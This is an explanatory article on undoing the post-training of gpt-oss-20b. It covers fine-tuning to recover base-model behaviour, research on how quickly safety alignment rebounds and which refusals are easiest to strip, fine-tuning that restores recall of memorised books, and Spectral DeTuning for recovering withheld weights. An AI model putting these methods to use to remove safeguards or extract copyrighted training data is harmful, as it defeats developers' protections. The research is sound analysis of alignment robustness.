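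This effect is probably strongest when the prompt gives the model little context. If a prompt contains ten lines of a Python program, the type of document is obvious, and training on FineWeb will hardly have changed how the model continues the program. But if someone generates text from an empty prompt to get an idea of what OpenAI trained on, the output will partly reflect Morris's choice of dataset.

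Morris used few training steps and a low learning rate, which limits both how far the model can drift towards FineWeb and how far it can move away from the assistant's behaviour. Without the base model for comparison, one can't tell whether the drift towards FineWeb or the leftover assistant behaviour is the larger error, or whether a longer run would have brought the model closer to the base.

### How large the error could be

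Measurements on other models give some idea of how far an assistant is from its base before any attempt to undo the post-training. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) measured the loss of 14 pairs of base and derived models on a million tokens of web text. The final assistant version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had a loss 0.354 nats per token higher than its base, so it gave the actual next token about 30% less probability on a geometric average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 of about the same size, the gap was only 0.050 nats, or 5% less probability.

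The gap differs sevenfold between these two ordinary assistants of similar size, so a figure from one family is little help in guessing another's. Neither is a reasoning model like gpt-oss. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports a much larger gap for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from a family that Alibaba trained to reason. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 18.1 before post-training and 50.1 after, a difference of about one nat per token. The text and model size differ from Yang's, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they make it plausible that gpt-oss-20b started out far from its base model.

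Yang also tried to close the gaps with a simple correction, which added a fixed bonus or penalty to the scores of 4,096 common tokens and rescaled the model's overall confidence. This recovered at most 36% of the lost accuracy, and under 6% for some assistants. Most of the error therefore seems to depend on context, although Yang cautions that a better fit might recover more. Morris changed the network itself, so his correction can depend on context and could in principle do much better, but how much better it did is unknown.

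Comparing losses is also a less strict test than measuring divergence, because two models can have the same average loss on a text while one predicts the dates better and the other predicts the grammar better. If gpt-oss-20b-base predicted web pages as well as other base models of its size, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that it makes the same predictions as OpenAI's base model.

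*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides direct evidence that a model can return to its old behaviour without returning to its old probabilities. Researchers fine-tuned models in one direction, then in the opposite direction until they scored as they had at the start. In every task and every repetition, the reversed models still gave the first round's training text a higher probability than the original model had.

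### What the book excerpts show

Memorised text seems to offer a way to test the fine-tuned model without the original base model, because anyone can check its output against a published book. The model reproduced text from three of the six books Morris tested, which may be a sign that fine-tuning uncovered something post-training had hidden.

That interpretation needs a control, and VentureBeat's account doesn't mention one. The obvious control is the unmodified gpt-oss-20b, given the same openings as plain text without the chat template. The fine-tuning would not explain the result if the unmodified model also continued three of the six, but would have restored access to the passages if that model continued none. Even if the six books were chosen at random, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 88%.

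Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) ran the full comparison on a different model, Llama-3.1-405B, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Meta published both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so the researchers could test the same books before post-training, after it, and after fine-tuning. They prompted the model with plot summaries and measured how much of each book's wording it reproduced. The base model reproduced a great deal, but the instruction-tuned version reproduced hardly more than expected by chance. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the instruction-tuned version regained most of the base model's ability to reproduce the books, including text from two French novels, although the fine-tuning was entirely in English.

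This makes the optimistic reading of Morris's test more likely. Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-4o and two other commercial-scale models on different texts and tested their recall of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, because training on text that was probably in the pretraining data seems to restore access to other text from that data. OpenAI's data very likely overlaps with the public web, where FineWeb's pages come from, so those pages should be the kind of text that works.

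But Liu and colleagues trained the models to expand a summary into a full passage, which is close to training them to recite, whereas Morris trained on web pages of every sort. Recovering "most" of the base model's recall also leaves some of it missing. If a researcher used gpt-oss-20b-base to find out whether OpenAI had trained on a certain book, a long verbatim passage would be strong evidence that it had, since the model is very unlikely to produce one by accident. A failure to recite the book would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the original base model might have been able to recite it.

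One of Morris's published samples shows the difficulty. The prompt is the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The model gets the next two lines right, but ends the fourth with "outgimbling" instead of "outgrabe" and continues with invented nonsense. OpenAI's base model may have reproduced the whole poem, or it may have made the same mistake.

### The test that would settle it

The missing measurement is possible for any model whose developer published the base. Olmo 3 would suit because it includes reasoning models and the Allen Institute published the checkpoints from each stage. A researcher would repeat Morris's procedure on a post-trained Olmo 3 reasoning model without using its base, keeping the same rank, number of steps and kind of text. They would then compare the probabilities that the resulting model and the real base assign to every possible next token, over many contexts.

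The measured divergence would depend a good deal on the choice of contexts. Held-out FineWeb pages would make the substitute look closer to the base than it generally is, since it trained on similar pages. Code, scientific papers, novels and languages other than English would show whether the recovery extends beyond web prose, and text generated by the base would show the divergence on the kinds of document to which the base assigns high probability. It would make sense to report each result separately as well as the average.

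A raw divergence figure would be hard to interpret without a comparison. The unmodified assistant gives the starting error, but a more useful comparison is the real base after the same fine-tuning on FineWeb. Yang used this kind of control for the corrections that took little compute, applying them to both the base and the assistant, because a correction fitted to a particular text can improve any model's predictions of it. The fine-tuned base's divergence would be due to FineWeb, and any further divergence in gpt-oss-20b-base would be mostly a remnant of post-training. By measuring both models at several points during training, the researcher could also see when the substitute is closest to the original base, and so how long a run like Morris's should last.

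This would give a range of errors for models with similar post-training, but not the error for gpt-oss itself. Yang's figures vary so much between families that researchers would need to test several before they could apply the range to OpenAI's model with much confidence. Expense is not a major obstacle. Yang's measurements on all 14 pairs took about 13.5 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, and fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model is a smaller job than Morris's.

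Zhang and colleagues have come closest to running this test. They compared the real base with a restored model, but they used perplexity and benchmark results rather than divergence. The passages they used to measure perplexity came from the same archive as the restoring text. Their models had also only been instruction-tuned, without the long reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model. Liu and colleagues also had the real base, but they measured only the recall of books. They mention earlier work by Nasr and colleagues, who fine-tuned commercial assistants to simply continue text again and extracted memorised snippets of 50 tokens or more. The developers of those assistants hadn't published the bases, so Nasr and colleagues couldn't measure the error either.

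Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try the method next on instruction-tuned models that don't reason, such as Qwen's. Alibaba has published the base models for many of those, so he could have measured how closely the method's results matched the real bases. No published result had come to light by December 2026.

No one has reported a similar recovery of gpt-oss-120b, though nothing in the method rules it out. The larger model does only about 40% more computation per token than the smaller one. It needs more than five times the memory, but at 16 bits per weight it would still fit on the eight chips that Morris used.

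## Why a small update can undo so much, and what it leaves behind

Morris changed less than 1% of gpt-oss-20b and got back most of the visible behaviour of a base model. A common explanation is that post-training makes only a shallow change to what a model learned in pretraining, so a little further training reverses it. That could be true of the model's behaviour without being true of its probabilities or weights.

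### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that post-trained models tend to spring back towards their pretrained state, a property they call elasticity. Their argument treats a language model as a compression program that uses about −log₂ p bits to store a token it predicted with probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. Because a model has limited capacity, it compresses several datasets best overall by favouring the largest.

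Suppose a model has learned from a million pretraining documents and a thousand post-training documents, and somebody adds a hundred documents of a new kind. The addition is a tenth of the size of the post-training data but only a ten-thousandth of the size of the pretraining data. Under simplifying assumptions, Ji and colleagues prove that the model's fit to each older dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

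size₁ · Δ₁ ≈ size₂ · Δ₂

Δ is the change in divergence between the model and a dataset. In the example, a disturbance that increases the divergence on pretraining text by 0.001 nats per token would increase it on post-training text by roughly 1 nat per token.

The proof assumes that the model compresses all three datasets at once, but real training is sequential, and someone who fine-tunes a released assistant usually has none of the pretraining data. The proof also covers only new datasets much smaller than the post-training data. A long run on new text pulls a model towards that text, as with FineWeb, and not necessarily back to its base. The proof gives a reason to expect elasticity, but experiments have to establish it.

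Ji and colleagues test for two effects, resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution during alignment. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return towards that distribution when it is trained in the opposite direction, and to return faster the more thoroughly it was aligned.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses written by later ones, and later checkpoints on responses written by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gap ranged from 0.096 down to 0.0002. Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so the difference may be because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable responses.

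The rebound experiments are more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews from IMDb, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They gave each model the first few tokens of a review and used a classifier to count how many of its continuations were positive. They did the same with safe and then unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for safety, and used another model to score how harmful the responses were.

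In both cases, the models with more positive or safe training started with better scores than the models with less, fell faster before the decline slowed, and ended with worse scores. This crossing is the best evidence for rebound, because a higher starting score would explain a larger fall but not a lower final score. The effect grew with model size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew with the amount of pretraining across checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model, taken at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

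A model is elastic, by the formal definition, if a simple procedure using much less data than the alignment did brings it back to within some fixed distance of the pretrained model. The definition doesn't specify how to measure that distance. The rebound experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show that the model's output probabilities also returned.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 harmless instruction examples. They then measured directly how far each fine-tuned model's probabilities diverged from those of its base model and those of the original assistant.

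| Model | Examples used | Divergence from base | Divergence from assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Training on examples with large gradients, which call for the largest adjustments to the weights, left each model closer to its base than training on the other examples did, even though nobody was trying to recover the base. This supports the idea that the distribution is elastic as well as the behaviour, but the movement was modest. The Llama model that had moved furthest was still more than three times as far from its base as from the assistant. The Qwen model ended closer to its base, perhaps because it started closer.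 Yang had found that post-training hardly changed how well Qwen2.5 predicts web text.

### The rebound and driving forces

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* explains reversal by calculating what a single step of training does. It defines the alignment score S as the probability that the model's completion belongs to some chosen set, such as safe answers or positive reviews. "Aligned" here only means belonging to that set. The change in S from a small step of supervised fine-tuning is proportional to

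P₊ · P₋ · (F_rebound + F_drive)

where P₊ is the probability of an aligned completion and P₋ is 1 − P₊. The rebound force depends on the model's current probabilities, and the driving force on the training data.

Both also depend on a quantity called the kernel, which describes how far training on one completion changes the model's scores for others. The formulas are simplest with an identity kernel, which means there is no such spillover. For completions one token long they become:

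F_rebound = −P₊ · Σaᵢ² + P₋ · Σbⱼ²

F_drive = Σpᵢaᵢ − Σpⱼbⱼ

In this notation, a describes how the model divides its probability among the aligned completions, b describes how it does so among the others, and p is how often each completion occurs in the training data. A sum of squares is 1 when all the probability is on one completion and 1/n when it is spread evenly over n of them.

Suppose a model gives an aligned completion 90% of the time, and its non-aligned completions are spread evenly over ten tokens. If its aligned completions are all the same token, as with a single stock refusal, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they are spread evenly over ten tokens, it is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. Both models have the same alignment score, but the force pushing the score down is about eleven times as large in the first.

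Training on the ten non-aligned completions in equal proportions adds a driving force of −0.1 in both cases. The total is −0.99 for the model with one stock refusal and −0.18 for the other, so the first model's score falls 5.5 times as fast.

The rebound force describes how easily training on other data can move the model from its present state. Despite the name, it does not pull on a model that nobody is training. If the model is trained on its own output, the driving force in the single-refusal case is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = +0.89, which exactly cancels the rebound force, so the model stays where it is.

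The rebound force also differs from the elasticity of Ji and colleagues in that its simplified formula has no term for pretraining. If both kinds of completion are spread over ten tokens, the force is zero when the model is aligned half the time, whatever the base model did. It pushes the score down above that point and up below it. Pretraining can affect the result through the kernel, but nothing in the simplified formula pulls the model back to its base.

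The experiments used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, after a short round of ordinary instruction tuning. Each further round of training used 8,192 examples, and the researchers ran each experiment three times. Safe behaviour collapsed quickly when they trained the models on unsafe answers. Bad behaviour was just as unstable, and models that had learned to give harmful or incorrect advice largely stopped after a few steps of training on good advice.

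The researchers also tested the prediction about narrowness. They taught Llama and Gemma to refuse harmful requests using four sets of responses, ranging from one fixed sentence to refusals rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical. When compared at the same level of safety, the models with narrower training lost that safety faster. This happened even when the second round of training used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. If gpt-oss's refusals are similarly formulaic, that would help explain why training on web pages was enough to remove some of them.

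### The residual imprint

The same experiments provide the best evidence that a reverted model still differs from the base model. Gemma models that had returned to their original score still assigned more probability to the first round's text than the base model did. The researchers tested this after first rounds of 128 to 1,024 steps. They counted a model as reverted if its score was within half a percentage point of the base model's for safety and sentiment, or within three points for bad advice, where they had only 44 test prompts.

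The table shows the excess over the base in nats per token, with the range over three runs.

| First round of training | After 128 steps | After 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 0.224–0.241 | 0.332–0.341 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.107–0.110 | 0.126–0.129 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.117–0.119 | 0.133–0.137 |
| Bad advice | 0.120–0.238 | 0.178–0.187 |

An excess of 0.33 nats means that the reverted model gave the tokens in the safe answers about 40% more probability, on a geometric average, even though it behaved no more safely than the base model.

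Some of this excess may come from the second round of training rather than the first. The comparison model had gone through neither round, and the two rounds used similar text. Training on negative film reviews teaches a model how film reviews sound, which makes positive ones more probable too. A better control would be a base model given only the second round.

The growth from 128 to 1,024 steps is less open to this objection, because all of those models went through both rounds. The growth was 0.10 to 0.11 nats per token for the safe answers and under 0.02 for film reviews, with no consistent growth for bad advice. Longer first rounds may have required longer second rounds to reverse, so this comparison could be confounded too. An increase of 0.10 nats per token makes a 100-token answer about 22,000 times as probable, though it may still be far too improbable to show up when someone reads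 samples.

The reverted models also relearned faster. When the researchers gave them the first round's data again, those that had originally trained on it for longer regained the behaviour sooner, although all started from the base model's score. This held for safe answers, bad advice and both kinds of review. For bad advice, a few training steps fully restored the behaviour. The researchers suggest that reversal changes how often a model produces aligned completions, but leaves some of what it learned about which ones to produce. They think the returning data match what remains, and so push the model towards the behaviour more strongly than they did the first time.

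Critics of gpt-oss-20b-base said that the assistant was still there underneath. The imprint experiments show that this can happen, that base-like samples can't rule it out, and that the imprint can vary a good deal with the type of training.

### How far post-training moves the weights

Each weight matrix in a post-trained checkpoint equals the base matrix plus an update, ΔW. If these updates are small or simple, that would help explain why a small correction can reverse their effect. Several groups have measured the updates by subtracting the weights of public base models from those of their post-trained versions, and the results depend heavily on the kind of post-training.

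*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of a model's weights unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from its V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, still had 86% of the base model's weights after more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

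These figures understate how much reinforcement learning changes the weights. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so a change of 0.00002 disappears when the weight is rounded for storage. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any change up to 0.00001 as no change, even though that is more than a full step for weights below about 0.002.

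In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected for the second problem by scaling the tolerance to each weight's size. They found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate so that small changes would survive rounding, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to change many weights very slightly rather than leave most of them unchanged.

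The two groups agree that supervised training usually changes more of the weights than reinforcement learning does. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this mainly to where the training text comes from. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, to which it already assigns high probability, so small adjustments are enough. Over 90% of the weights stayed the same when they applied supervised training to answers the model itself had written, compared with under 8% when they trained on preferences over unfamiliar text.

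Studies of the rank of the updates seem to contradict each other. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from reinforcement learning have over 99% of the maximum possible rank. But in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) recovered, on average, 99.17% of the trained model's reasoning performance with only a rank-1 update to each weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. Cai and colleagues kept only the largest of these from each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the base model.

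Both results can be right because rank counts every independent direction of change, however slight. An update can have one large component that improves reasoning and thousands of tiny ones that barely affect it. The tiny ones may still matter for other purposes. Cai and colleagues tested reasoning, and a model that solves the same mathematics problems won't necessarily assign the same probabilities to the text of a novel.

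Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* offers a reason why a small update might be enough. Its lead author is John Schulman, whose conversation with Morris led to the low-rank approach. If the only feedback in reinforcement learning is whether each attempt succeeded, the model gets about one bit of information per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so it got about 5.3 million bits, which is fewer than the number of trainable values in a typical low-rank correction. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. Supervised training provides information with every token, so it can provide thousands of times as much per example.

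Rank is an imperfect measure of how much an update can do. Kazakov (2026) found in *Structure Over Scale* that LoRA trained by reinforcement learning was stable at low ranks but failed abruptly at higher ones, while other methods with similarly few parameters kept working.

A small update can also substantially change what people can do with a model, by making abilities the base model already has far easier to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that makes a given model perform well on a task, counting any data or extra weights the program contains. Some programs of only 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. But pretrained checkpoints typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, and post-training cut this by several orders of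 magnitude.

The same measure can be applied to undoing post-training. Stored at 16 bits per number, the 60 million parameters that Morris reported take up about 120 megabytes, so making gpt-oss-20b write as his model does requires at most that much information. Matching the withheld base could require more.

If the post-training update is simple, a small and equally simple correction, its negative, would cancel it, but an outsider has to find that correction without the base model. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids changing a weight matrix along the directions in which it acts most strongly, whereas supervised training concentrates its changes there. Training on web pages is supervised, so it probably changes the weights differently from how reinforcement learning did. It can restore the base model's behaviour by adding a second change on top of the first,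 which may be why traces of post-training remain after the reversal.

### Whether these findings apply to gpt-oss

The experiments on rebound and the residual imprint used supervised training on at most about 10,000 examples per round, with models of no more than 8 billion parameters. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* restricts its theory to supervised training on limited data and leaves open whether it holds at industrial scale. OpenAI's post-training of gpt-oss also included a large amount of reinforcement learning, and perhaps distillation.

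Reinforcement learning alone probably changed the weights of gpt-oss less than the amount of compute it used would suggest. The model that changed least in Zhu and colleagues' comparison was a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a design similar to gpt-oss, and 91.7% of its stored weights stayed the same. But that figure covers only an extra round of reinforcement learning on a model that already had post-training. Longer runs also change more of the weights. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 3,000 steps on varied tasks, only 36% to 38% of the weights stayed the same, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that more weights change as training continues.

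Cai and colleagues found that updates from supervised fine-tuning and distillation were 10 to 100 times as large as those from reinforcement learning, and that no single component accounted for their effect. When DeepSeek trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's output, only 2.8% of the stored weights stayed the same. If gpt-oss learned much of its reasoning from other models' written reasoning, that training may account for most of its distance from the base model, and the findings about small, simple updates wouldn't apply to it.

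The compression argument gives no clear prediction for gpt-oss either. On that argument, post-training is fragile because it uses so much less data than pretraining, but a long reinforcement learning run can involve a lot of text. Five million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would come to 50 billion tokens, or 1% of a pretraining set of 5 trillion. Ten thousand supervised examples of 500 tokens each would come to one millionth of it. By that count, the reinforcement learning should be 10,000 times harder to dislodge. But the five million attempts supply only about five million bits of reward, which makes the run look tiny again. The theorem doesn't settle which count is right, because it covers fixed datasets, not text that the model generates during training.

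How early a model is first trained on assistant-like text also matters. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained small models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, mixing some of the later post-training data into pretraining for some of them. In one experiment, the 135-million-parameter models performed almost equally well after post-training on text about music, whether or not their pretraining had included such text. After further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models whose pretraining had included music text retained more of what they had learned about music. The same held when every model was trained on the same total amount of music text.

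If OpenAI included conversations or written reasoning in pretraining, as many developers now do in mid-training, gpt-oss's base model would have had some assistant behaviour before post-training. That behaviour would be unusually hard to remove, and someone who fine-tuned the released model until no trace of the assistant remained would remove behaviour that the base model had.

Morris's gpt-oss-20b-base still produces reasoning when used with OpenAI's chat template, which suggests that an imprint of the post-training remains. An outsider could look for a second sign by training it and another developer's base model of similar size on the same small set of gpt-oss's answers, then comparing how quickly each picks up the assistant's manner. If Morris's model learned much faster, that would suggest an imprint, but base models learn at different speeds anyway, so the comparison couldn't show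 how large the imprint is.

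## Recovering the exact weights

Morris made gpt-oss-20b-base by further modifying OpenAI's post-trained weights, so it behaves in many ways like a base model but doesn't have the original base model's weights. Horwitz and colleagues have recovered the original weights of other models almost exactly, using a method called Spectral DeTuning. The method requires several models fine-tuned from the same source model with LoRA, and OpenAI has published no LoRA fine-tunes of the gpt-oss base model.

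Post-training usually changes a model's weights only slightly. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) reports that when a vision model was fine-tuned on pictures of cars, the change in its weights was typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the weights themselves. A released checkpoint can therefore be within 1% of its base model, measured by distance, before any attempt at recovery, but that small difference contains everything post-training changed.

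### How Spectral DeTuning works

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one source model n times with LoRA, adds each correction to the weights and publishes only the sums. For any one weight matrix, variant i is then

W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where W is the source matrix, which all the variants share, and Mᵢ is a correction of rank at most r. An outsider sees each W′ᵢ, but neither W nor the corrections. Spectral DeTuning looks for the W and Mᵢ that minimise

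Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², with every Mᵢ of rank r or less

which is the total squared mismatch between the variants and their reconstructions.

Solving for W and the corrections together is hard, but solving for either is easy when the other is known. The method starts with the average of the variants as its estimate of W. It subtracts that estimate from each variant and keeps the r largest rank-1 components of the difference as its estimate of that variant's correction. It then subtracts each correction from its variant and averages the results to get a better estimate of W. The experiments repeated these two steps 300 to 1,000 times.

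A small example shows how the guess improves. Let the source be a 4 by 4 matrix of zeros, and let three variants each add 3 to a different diagonal entry, so that every correction has rank 1. The first guess is the average of the variants, which has 1 in each of those three entries. Subtracting it from the first variant leaves 2 in the first entry and −1 in the other two. The largest component is the 2, and removing it from the variant leaves 3 − 2 = 1 in that entry and zeros elsewhere. The other variants work out the same way, so the new average has 1/3 in each of the three entries. The next round gives 1/9, and the guess is soon indistinguishable from zero.

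The calculation uses no training data and never runs the model. It treats each matrix separately, so it is easy to divide among machines. A cluster of old desktop graphics cards can recover Mistral-7B in under five minutes.

The outsider doesn't need to know the ranks in advance. Subtracting one variant from another cancels W and leaves Mᵢ − Mⱼ, whose rank is at most the sum of the ranks of Mᵢ and Mⱼ. Horwitz and colleagues compared every pair and correctly worked out the individual ranks in hundreds of test combinations. The same subtraction can be used to detect a variant built on a different base model. When they mixed a model built on Stable Diffusion 1.4 into a set built on version 1.5, its differences from the others had full rank.

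### What the method recovered

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on three source models, with 15 variants of each: the image classifier ViT, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. The Stable Diffusion variants came from Civitai, a public site for sharing such models, and the researchers trained the rest. They trained Mistral with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and tested the recovery after each stage.

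The main error measure, W-Error, is the base-10 logarithm of each recovered matrix's mean squared error, averaged over all the matrices. A value of −16 corresponds to a typical error of 0.00000001 per weight. The table compares the recovered weights with two simple substitutes for the source: a single variant and the average of the variants.

| Source model | Variants used | Single variant | Average of variants | Spectral DeTuning |
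|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The recovered models' outputs also closely matched the originals'. For ViT, the distance from the original model's internal activations was 0.1 for a single variant and 0.000001 for the recovered model. For Stable Diffusion, a measure of how different two images look fell from 0.51 to 0.009. The recovered Mistral models mostly wrote text very close in meaning to the original's, though after supervised fine-tuning the results varied considerably depending on which 12 variants the researchers sampled.

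Averaging logarithms makes the method look better, because a few badly recovered matrices hardly affect the result. For Stable Diffusion, over 95% of the matrices reached −16 or better, but the rest may not have. Any that fell short would dominate the summed distance that the paper uses in its formal definition of success.

Users of this method, unlike users of Morris's, can get a good idea of whether it has worked. Measuring the mismatch that the method minimises doesn't require the base model's weights, and in a Stable Diffusion run the logarithm of the mismatch had a correlation of 0.994 with the true error.

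All three sources are public, and there is no known case of anyone using the method to recover a base model that its developer had withheld. Horwitz and colleagues presented the method partly as a warning. In 2024 they knew of no developer that had published several LoRA-aligned versions of one foundation model.

Even then, rounding could interfere with the recovery. The typical weight in the DPO variants had changed by only about 0.00001, while rounding a weight near 0.01 to bfloat16 for publication can shift it by up to 0.00003. These rounding errors don't have low rank, so they would obscure the low-rank structure the method depends on. The tiny errors in the table are possible only because the experiments kept the variants at much higher precision.

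### Why it takes several low-rank variants

Counting equations and unknowns explains why one release is never enough. Each variant of a d × k matrix supplies dk known numbers, so n variants supply ndk equations. The source contributes dk unknowns. A correction of rank r is a product BA whose two factors have r(d + k) entries between them, but r² of those are redundant, because multiplying B by any invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse gives the same product. Each correction therefore contributes r(d + k − r) unknowns. The variants can determine the source only if

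ndk ≥ dk + nr(d + k − r)

This condition is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that a unique answer exists or that an algorithm will find it. With one variant, the condition becomes 0 ≥ r(d + k − r), which is false for any nonzero correction.

The query matrices in Mistral-7B, which form part of its attention mechanism, are 4,096 by 4,096, and the experiments used rank 64:

| Rank | Variants | Equations | Unknowns | Condition met? |
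|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 16,777,216 | 17,297,408 | No, short by 520,192 |
| 64 | 2 | 33,554,432 | 17,817,600 | Yes |
| 64 | 8 | 134,217,728 | 20,938,752 | Yes |
| 4,096 | 1 | 16,777,216 | 33,554,432 | No, short by 16,777,216 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 134,217,728 | 150,994,944 | No, short by 16,777,216 |

At full rank, each new variant adds 16,777,216 equations and exactly as many unknowns, so publishing more variants doesn't change the shortfall of equations.

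Two low-rank variants meet the condition but aren't enough to determine the base weights. If the variants are W + M₁ and W + M₂, then W + M₁ + M₂ fits them as well as W does, because it differs from the first by M₂ and from the second by M₁, which both have low rank. A third variant normally rules out this alternative. In exact arithmetic, three variants are generally enough to determine the base weights if the corrections have low rank and point in unrelated directions.

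Real corrections are often related, which is probably one reason recovering Mistral's weights took eight or twelve variants. Horwitz and colleagues trained those variants on random 80% subsets of the same data, so the corrections probably had a lot in common. *Triple Component Matrix Factorization* (2024) studies the similar problem of splitting several matrices into shared parts, individual parts and noise. In general, infinitely many splits fit the data, but the paper proves that exact separation is possible when the parts overlap little. If every variant contains the same change, no calculation on the variants can separate that change from the source.

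The algorithm can also fail when equations far outnumber unknowns. At rank 32, five ViT variants give 2,949,120 equations for 830,464 unknowns for each 768-by-768 matrix. Yet raising the rank from 16 to 32 worsened the W-Error from −13.5 to −4.8 in the worse of two sets of runs, which is hardly better than using a fine-tuned model unchanged.

### Why the gpt-oss release doesn't determine its base

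OpenAI published one post-trained checkpoint of each size. The two sizes can't be variants of each other because they have different numbers of layers and experts. So n is 1 for each model, and the counting condition fails.

OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained every weight or used LoRA, but a large developer would presumably have trained at full rank. Each 2,880 by 2,880 expert matrix would then give 8,294,400 equations for 16,588,800 unknowns. Even if post-training had made only a rank-1 change to each matrix, each would have 5,759 more unknowns than equations, or about 13 million more across the 2,304 expert matrices of gpt-oss-20b.

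Later releases don't help recover the base weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes the two safeguard models as fine-tunes of their gpt-oss counterparts. Subtracting gpt-oss-20b from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would therefore show only what the extra training changed, since that training started from gpt-oss-20b and not from the withheld base model.

Models made by outsiders don't help recover the withheld base. With enough LoRA fine-tunes of gpt-oss-20b, Spectral DeTuning could reconstruct only gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes such families as trees in which every model except the root has one parent. The withheld base is the parent of gpt-oss-20b and has no other public child. Recovering it would take siblings of gpt-oss-20b, which only OpenAI can make.

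Suppose that a certain weight is 2.1 in base model A and 3.6 in base model B. The two developers use different post-training data, which raises the weight by 0.9 in A and lowers it by 0.6 in B, so both finish at 3.0. If every other weight also ends up the same in both models, the developers publish identical files. An outsider cannot tell from those files whether they came from A or B, because any test gives the same result in both cases.

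Two base models that differ slightly can go through the same post-training and yield identical expert weights in gpt-oss, because OpenAI rounded those weights. Their compact format allows only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative, multiplied by a scale that each block of 32 weights shares. A weight that ends post-training at 2.6 and one that ends at 3.4 are both stored as 3 in the published file. Expert weights make up 91% of the smaller model's 20.9 billion weights and 98% of the larger model's.

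Many pairs of candidates are implausible. A base model has to predict ordinary text well, and the change from base to assistant has to be one that post-training could have made. These two constraints exclude almost all arbitrary sets of numbers, but they leave more than one candidate, because a base model with slightly different weights would predict text almost equally well.

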